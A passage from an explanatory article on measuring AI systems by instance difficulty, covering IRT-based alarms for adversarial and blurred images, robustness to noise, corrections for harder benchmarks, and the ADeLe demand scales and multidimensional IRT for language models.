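The table gives their results, with an added column for the error that the 1PL formula predicts if all the images in a batch are equally difficult. On that assumption, the classifier's error of 0.20 per cent on the original images, which have a difficulty of −3.07, implies an ability of about 3.14. The formula then gives the other expected errors from that ability.

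| Images | Mean predicted difficulty | Expected error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.07 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Adversarial | −2.77 | 0.27% | 100% |
| Watermarked | −3.09 | 0.20% | 0% |
| Light blur | −3.05 | 0.20% | 0.80% |
| Medium blur | −2.75 | 0.28% | 17.03% |
| Heavy blur | −2.45 | 0.37% | 76.50% |

The adversarial result is unmistakable. The classifier got every image wrong, although the difficulty model rated them as only slightly harder than the originals.

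The watermark result is much weaker. The classifier made two errors on the original images and none on the watermarked ones. If its true error rate were 0.20 per cent in both cases, it would make no errors on 1,000 images about 13.5 per cent of the time. The researchers consider this difference clear enough to detect Clever Hans effects, but a classifier that is already 99.8 per cent accurate has almost no room to improve. Adding watermarks to the heavily blurred images would have been a better test, because a helpful watermark could have prevented hundreds of errors.

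The researchers treat blur as a case where difficulty and error rise together, as they should. Both do rise, but by very different amounts. Heavy blur produced about 200 times the expected error. Varied difficulties within the batch cannot explain this. If blur made every image harder by the same 0.62, the 1PL formula would allow the error to grow by a factor of at most 1.86, however much the images differed from one another. Medium blur and the adversarial changes led to almost the same predicted difficulty, but to errors of 17 and 100 per cent. (A share of 1,000 images cannot be exactly 17.03 per cent, so that figure may be an average over several runs or a slip.)

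Ordinary blur would therefore also set off the alarm. This is probably because the difficulty model learned only from clean digits and classifiers' results on them, so it had no examples of what blur does. The model also gives plausible-looking values for images that are not digits. Its average prediction for 1,000 pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST was −2.75, against −3.10 for digits. The researchers interpret this to mean that the clothes would be slightly harder to classify using the digit labels. But no digit is the right answer for a picture of a shirt, so the predicted difficulty has no clear meaning.

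The alarm can show that a system's results differ from its usual results on benchmark instances with the same predicted difficulty. It cannot identify the cause, which might be an attack, a dirty lens or inaccurate difficulty predictions. The jump in error from 0.2 to 100 per cent would be obvious even without a difficulty model. The model can rule out one harmless explanation, that the batch happened to contain unusually hard digits, but only if its predictions still hold for that batch. The alarm also needs the correct answers to calculate the error, so it suits an audit, where people have labelled a sample, better than live use.

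### Robustness to noise

Two follow-up studies also compared systems at each level of difficulty, but used observed rather than predicted difficulty to avoid the errors of a difficulty model. In *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty* (2022), Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues tested how easily random noise changes a classifier's answers. They used 18 classifiers of different types on three datasets: letter, optdigits (scanned digits) and sensor readings from a robot that follows walls. They estimated 1PL difficulties from the results of up to 2,000 earlier models per dataset, then added noise to varying proportions of the test instances in each difficulty bin, from 0% to 100%. For numerical features, the typical change was a fifth of the feature's standard deviation.

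They measured how closely each classifier's answers on the noisy instances agreed with its answers on the clean ones, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They measured agreement rather than accuracy because noise can change an instance so much that its original label no longer applies.

Noise usually changed the answers most on the hardest instances. The researchers suggest that these instances lie near the boundary between two classes, where a small shift can change the answer. But for naive Bayes the amount of noise mattered more than difficulty, and for a few other classifiers neither had much effect.

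On optdigits, some classifiers were less stable on easy instances than on medium ones. In the easiest bin, JRip labelled 479 clean images as sixes but only 256 after the researchers added noise to all of them. A system therefore does not always withstand noise best on the instances that are easy under normal conditions. The researchers describe the study as work in progress, and three datasets are too few to tell how common such exceptions are.

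They also suggest using the curves to let a system handle only the easy instances on which it is robust. Doing this for new instances would require predicting their difficulty, and the optdigits result means that users would first have to check that the system is robust on easy instances.

### Benchmarks made deliberately hard

When systems start to score very highly on a benchmark, its builders often add instances that existing systems fail. Scores then drop, but the drop might only reflect the harder mixture of instances. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues show how to recover the score a system would have had on the original mixture. They measure its accuracy at each level of difficulty on the harder benchmark, then average these accuracies, weighting each level by its share of the original instances.

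They tested this by making harder versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the simplest version, half the images were a random sample and half were the hardest of the remaining images. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of the systems in the 2022 study, and grouped the difficulties into five bins. A convolutional network trained on the harder CIFAR-10 was 69.05 per cent accurate on test images from that version. Reweighting its results to match the original mixture of difficulties gave an estimate of 76.42 per cent, and its actual accuracy on that mixture was 76.69 per cent. Almost all of the apparent drop in accuracy therefore came from the choice of test images.

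The correction was less accurate when the researchers selected equal numbers of hard images from each class. For a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, it gave 78.75 per cent, while the actual figure was 74.97 per cent. Shirts make up a large share of the hardest clothes in the original data. The formula requires the images within a difficulty level to remain of the same kind, but balancing the classes replaced many of the shirts with other items.

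The same problem can arise when people write new hard questions instead of selecting them from existing data, since the new questions may differ from the old ones in more than difficulty. Measuring difficulty also risks being circular if it relies on the same systems whose failures determined which instances to add. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring difficulty with techniques that existed before the builders began making the benchmark harder.

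The curves also showed that networks trained on the harder datasets generally did better on the hardest images but worse on easier ones, especially when the researchers had removed the easiest images from the training data. Overall accuracy did not show this effect. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports a related result, that language models trained on only easy or only hard data failed to generalise to other levels of difficulty.

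## From one difficulty score to ability profiles in Hernández-Orallo's programme

The 2022 paper is part of a research programme that its co-author José Hernández-Orallo has pursued since the 1990s. He is a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge and a member of the EU AI Office's scientific panel. The programme aims to infer what a system can do from how its results change as tasks become more demanding. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because it depends on the benchmark as well as the system. A system that scores 80 per cent on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 50 per cent on a hard test.

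The programme first measured difficulty from the task itself, without a population of test-takers. In the C-tests that Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, the test-taker continues a series of letters, and the difficulty of the series is the complexity of the simplest rule that generates it. The series a, d, g, j skips two letters each time. The series a, z, c, y, e, x is more complex because it interleaves two sequences, one running forwards and one backwards. This method works when researchers generate the tasks from rules, but nobody knows the simplest rule for reading a smudged 5. The 2016 and 2019 studies of classifiers therefore used IRT to estimate difficulty from the classifiers' results.

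In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues added a measure of generality. Suppose two systems solve the same number of tasks. One solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, while the other solves hard tasks of one kind and fails easy tasks of another. The first is more general. The 2022 paper then extended the fitted difficulty scores to instances that no system had tried.

### Two limits of a single fitted difficulty

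An item's fitted difficulty can change with the population used to fit it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, write in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026) that IRT parameters "depend heavily on the population of systems and benchmarks used" and so go out of date quickly.

Suppose 90 per cent of a group of language models fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers. If we simplify by giving every model an ability of 0, the problem has a 1PL difficulty of 2.20. If we then replace half the models with ones that can run code and always get the answer right, the failure rate drops to 45 per cent and the difficulty to −0.20, even though the problem is the same.

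Defenders of IRT can answer that if the 1PL model were exactly right, a new population would shift every difficulty and ability by the same amount, so all comparisons would survive. But the shift is uneven, because the ability to run code makes arithmetic easier without making poetry easier. Under 1PL, the order of systems that have all attempted the same instances still survives, because it depends only on how many each one solved, but their predicted chances of solving particular instances change. Under 2PL, even the order can change, because a new population can alter the weight of each instance.

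Studies using related methods show that such results can be unstable. Two research groups applied factor analysis, which infers a few hidden abilities from many test scores, to language models' benchmark results. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor a few months later. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the different samples of models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) that AI benchmark data often departs from the human testing conditions for which researchers developed IRT.

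The other limit is that one number cannot show which capability the system lacked. If a system of ability 1 fails a question of difficulty 3, the failure is unsurprising, but the cause could be the question's length, its chemistry or its arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues write that often "one single ability-difficulty pair is not sufficient" to account for the results.

### Assessors and capability models

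Developers who only want to predict whether one system will succeed don't need a difficulty score. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposes that they run the system on instances it did not see in training, record each success and failure, and train a second model, called an assessor, to predict these results from the instances. This requires many results from that system but none from any other. In one study that Zhou and colleagues describe, a small language model used as an assessor screened out nearly half of a larger model's failures.

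An assessor, however, predicts how a particular system will perform on an item, whereas a difficulty model estimates how hard the item is for systems in general. Suppose that a classifier misreads every 7 with a crossbar, although other classifiers read such digits easily. An assessor will learn to predict those failures, which helps a user decide whether to trust the classifier with the next digit. A difficulty model will rate the same digits as easy, which helps an engineer notice that the failures are abnormal. Most assessors also explain little, because they rely on features that people cannot interpret, and Zhou and colleagues write that they typically extrapolate poorly to new kinds of task.

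Capability models explain more about a system's results than a single difficulty score does. Burnell and colleagues (2022) related systems' results to features that researchers had identified in each instance, and Burden and colleagues (2023) built a statistical model on the same principle. Experts decide which capabilities a set of tasks requires, such as vision and navigation, and label how much of each capability every instance demands. Bayesian inference then estimates the capability levels that best account for the system's successes and failures. If a simulated robot reaches nearby objects but not distant ones, however visible they are, its estimated navigation ability will be low. The model can also predict whether the system will succeed on a new instance, once someone has labelled it. The drawback is that experts must design a model for each set of tasks and label the instances.

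### How ADeLe works

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, uses a language model to do the labelling. Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes, because a system may answer a common question from memory or fail a question that contains ten simple sums. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

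Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and three examples for each level. The researchers aimed to set the levels so that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) would succeed at level l, which means about one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb on real people.

GPT-4o then scores each question on every scale. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4o to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks this way.

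To measure a system's abilities, they run it on these questions and fit a characteristic curve for each scale, with the demand level in place of difficulty. At each level they keep only the questions that have no higher demand on any other scale. The system's ability is the level at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, estimated from 3,785 questions on which its accuracy was 62 per cent. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest of these questions would push its accuracy below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. The 18 abilities form the system's ability profile, which doesn't depend on other systems' results.

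In a preprint of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use an example with four scales to show how to explain a failure. A system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and an instance has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system's ability exceeds the demand on every scale except the second, where the demand is 4 and the ability is only 2. The researchers therefore predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low.

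That prediction assumes that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. The supplement tests a formula that relaxes this assumption by applying the logistic function to each ability minus the matching demand and then averaging the results. Without the term for guessing, the example gives 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88, which have an ordinary average of 0.67 and a geometric mean of 0.52. A compromise between the two, which best separated successes from failures in the researchers' tests, gives 0.57. None of these averages clearly predicts failure, whereas the lowest value, 0.12, does. Comparing two profiles can show where a system falls short, but researchers need data to learn how much one shortfall matters.

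The *Nature* version replaces this example with a real system, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model. It has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model answers 90.5 per cent of the benchmark correctly. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, it scores 13.3 per cent. The profile correctly indicates which benchmark is harder for the model, but the profile alone would not predict a score as low as 13 per cent, because an ability slightly above a demand implies better than even odds of success. Several high demands in one question probably compound one another.

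The evidence for such explanations is a correlation between demand and success across existing questions, though Zhou and colleagues call the explanations causal. To test for a cause, researchers would have to rewrite a question so that only one demand drops.

### How well the demand scores predict success

To predict success, the researchers train a separate random forest for each system rather than comparing profiles. Each forest takes a question's 19 scores and outputs the system's chance of success, so it is an assessor with features that people can read. They compare it with two other assessors: a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they fine-tuned on the text of the questions, and a random forest that uses GloVe, an older set of word embeddings.

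The table gives the average AUC across 15 language models, with more weight for the more accurate models. In the second and third rows, the researchers held back whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The last column comes from a simpler baseline in the supplement, for which GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. (The supplement's captions for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped, and the table corrects for this.)

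| Questions tested | 19 demand scores | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the demand scores matched the fine-tuned model with about four seconds of training per system, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor. Their predicted success rates were also closer to the actual rates, with an average gap of 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. On new benchmarks, the gaps were 4 and 12 points respectively.

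The word embeddings are a weak baseline. Truong and colleagues had already obtained good predictions from the embeddings of a modern language model, which would have been a stronger one. An AUC of 0.48 is slightly worse than guessing, and the AUC for GPT-4o was 0.40. One possible cause is that removing a hard benchmark leaves an easier training set, which raises the predicted chance of success on exactly the questions that the system will fail.

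The last column matters most for the choice between one difficulty score and a profile. On familiar tasks, the 19 scores beat the single rating by 0.11. On new benchmarks the lead shrinks to 0.05, and the single rating does about as well as the fine-tuned model. For the two largest distilled DeepSeek models, the single rating was marginally better than all 19 scores, at 0.70 against 0.69 and 0.71 against 0.70. These results do not settle how the 2022 method would compare, because the single rating is GPT-4o's impression of difficulty rather than a difficulty fitted from results. The regression step in the 2022 method is meant to predict results on new instances, which Zhou and colleagues write that traditional IRT cannot do. A closer comparison would use a regression model that predicts fitted difficulty from the same questions.

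Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the project, describes the results more generously in *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers. It reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, even on unfamiliar tasks. This figure is probably the AUC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. An AUC is not the share of predictions that are correct, and on new benchmarks it was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama.

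### Objections to the demand scales

GPT-4o, a language model, scored the questions, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. To check its scores, five of the researchers rated 900 cases, with three people on each, and then discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.86 against the human consensus on an index where 1 means perfect agreement, slightly higher than the 0.83 among the humans before their discussion. Agreement at this level can still leave large differences in rated difficulty. Under the usual formula, two raters who always differed by one level would score about 0.83, and one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people could succeed.

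A better defence is that the choice of annotator makes little difference. With DeepSeek-V3 as annotator, the average AUC was 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Even with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.80 and 0.71. GPT-4o remained the most predictable of the 15 models when another model annotated the tasks, so its predictability does not come from rating the tasks it was tested on.

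The scales may not measure separate capabilities. Six of the 19 scores predict almost as well as the full set, with an AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. Two pairs of scales, both involving abstraction, have correlations above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues reply that two capabilities are distinct if a task could require one without the other, even when current benchmarks rarely separate them. They also find that the most useful scores vary between families of models. Logical reasoning ranks second for the Llama models but is not among the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models, so a shorter list chosen for one family could fail for another.

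That reply justifies keeping many scales, but other demands can still affect each ability estimate. At level 4 of logical reasoning, the method keeps both questions that need no specialist knowledge and questions that also need level 4 chemistry. A battery with more of the second kind would probably produce lower estimates of reasoning ability. The supplement acknowledges that the estimates depend on how demands are correlated in the battery. A system's ability estimate in ADeLe therefore doesn't depend on which other systems are tested, but it still depends partly on which questions are used. The evidence for some scales is also limited. Only about 300 questions contribute to the estimate of the ability to understand other minds, and systems did not fail more often on questions with higher demands for spatial reasoning.

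The 15 models are old. The newest, OpenAI's o1 and the distilled DeepSeek models, date from December 2024 and January 2025. The strongest already succeeded on many questions at level 5, the top of the scale, so their abilities above 5 are extrapolations. The curve fit assumes that success falls to zero by level 20 and gives this assumption half of the total weight. Prediction also got worse for o1, the strongest model. On new benchmarks, the AUC for o1 was 0.71, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama's 0.70.

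The researchers propose adding harder questions and a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, while leaving the existing levels unchanged. Old and new systems would then share a scale, which refitting an IRT model does not guarantee. But data from the harder questions would also replace the extrapolated part of the old curves, which could change the ability scores of systems near the top. Microsoft says GPT-5 shows gains in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no ability scores for it.

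### Inferring the dimensions from results

Researchers can also infer the number of abilities from the results. Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each system and how strongly success on each question depends on each ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, applied this method to 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety.

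The most useful findings concern benchmarks that do not measure what their names suggest. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually count it as a safety benchmark, but its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low score may therefore mean that a model mixed up the people in the question. ADeLe's rubrics can also reveal such extra demands, but only if someone has written a scale for them.

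BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 per cent of held-out answers, compared with 70 per cent for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. Other models had answered these questions, but BenchMIRT has no parameters for a question that no model has tried, which is the limitation that led to difficulty prediction. Ai2 acknowledges that BenchMIRT's dimensions also depend on which benchmarks are selected. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests, so a safety dimension was to be expected. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

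In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches for mathematics. They define 35 abilities in advance and specify which ones each question requires, then use multidimensional IRT to estimate how much of each ability a model has. The abilities have clear meanings from the start, as in ADeLe, and the method can predict results on unseen questions. However, the taxonomy covers only mathematics.
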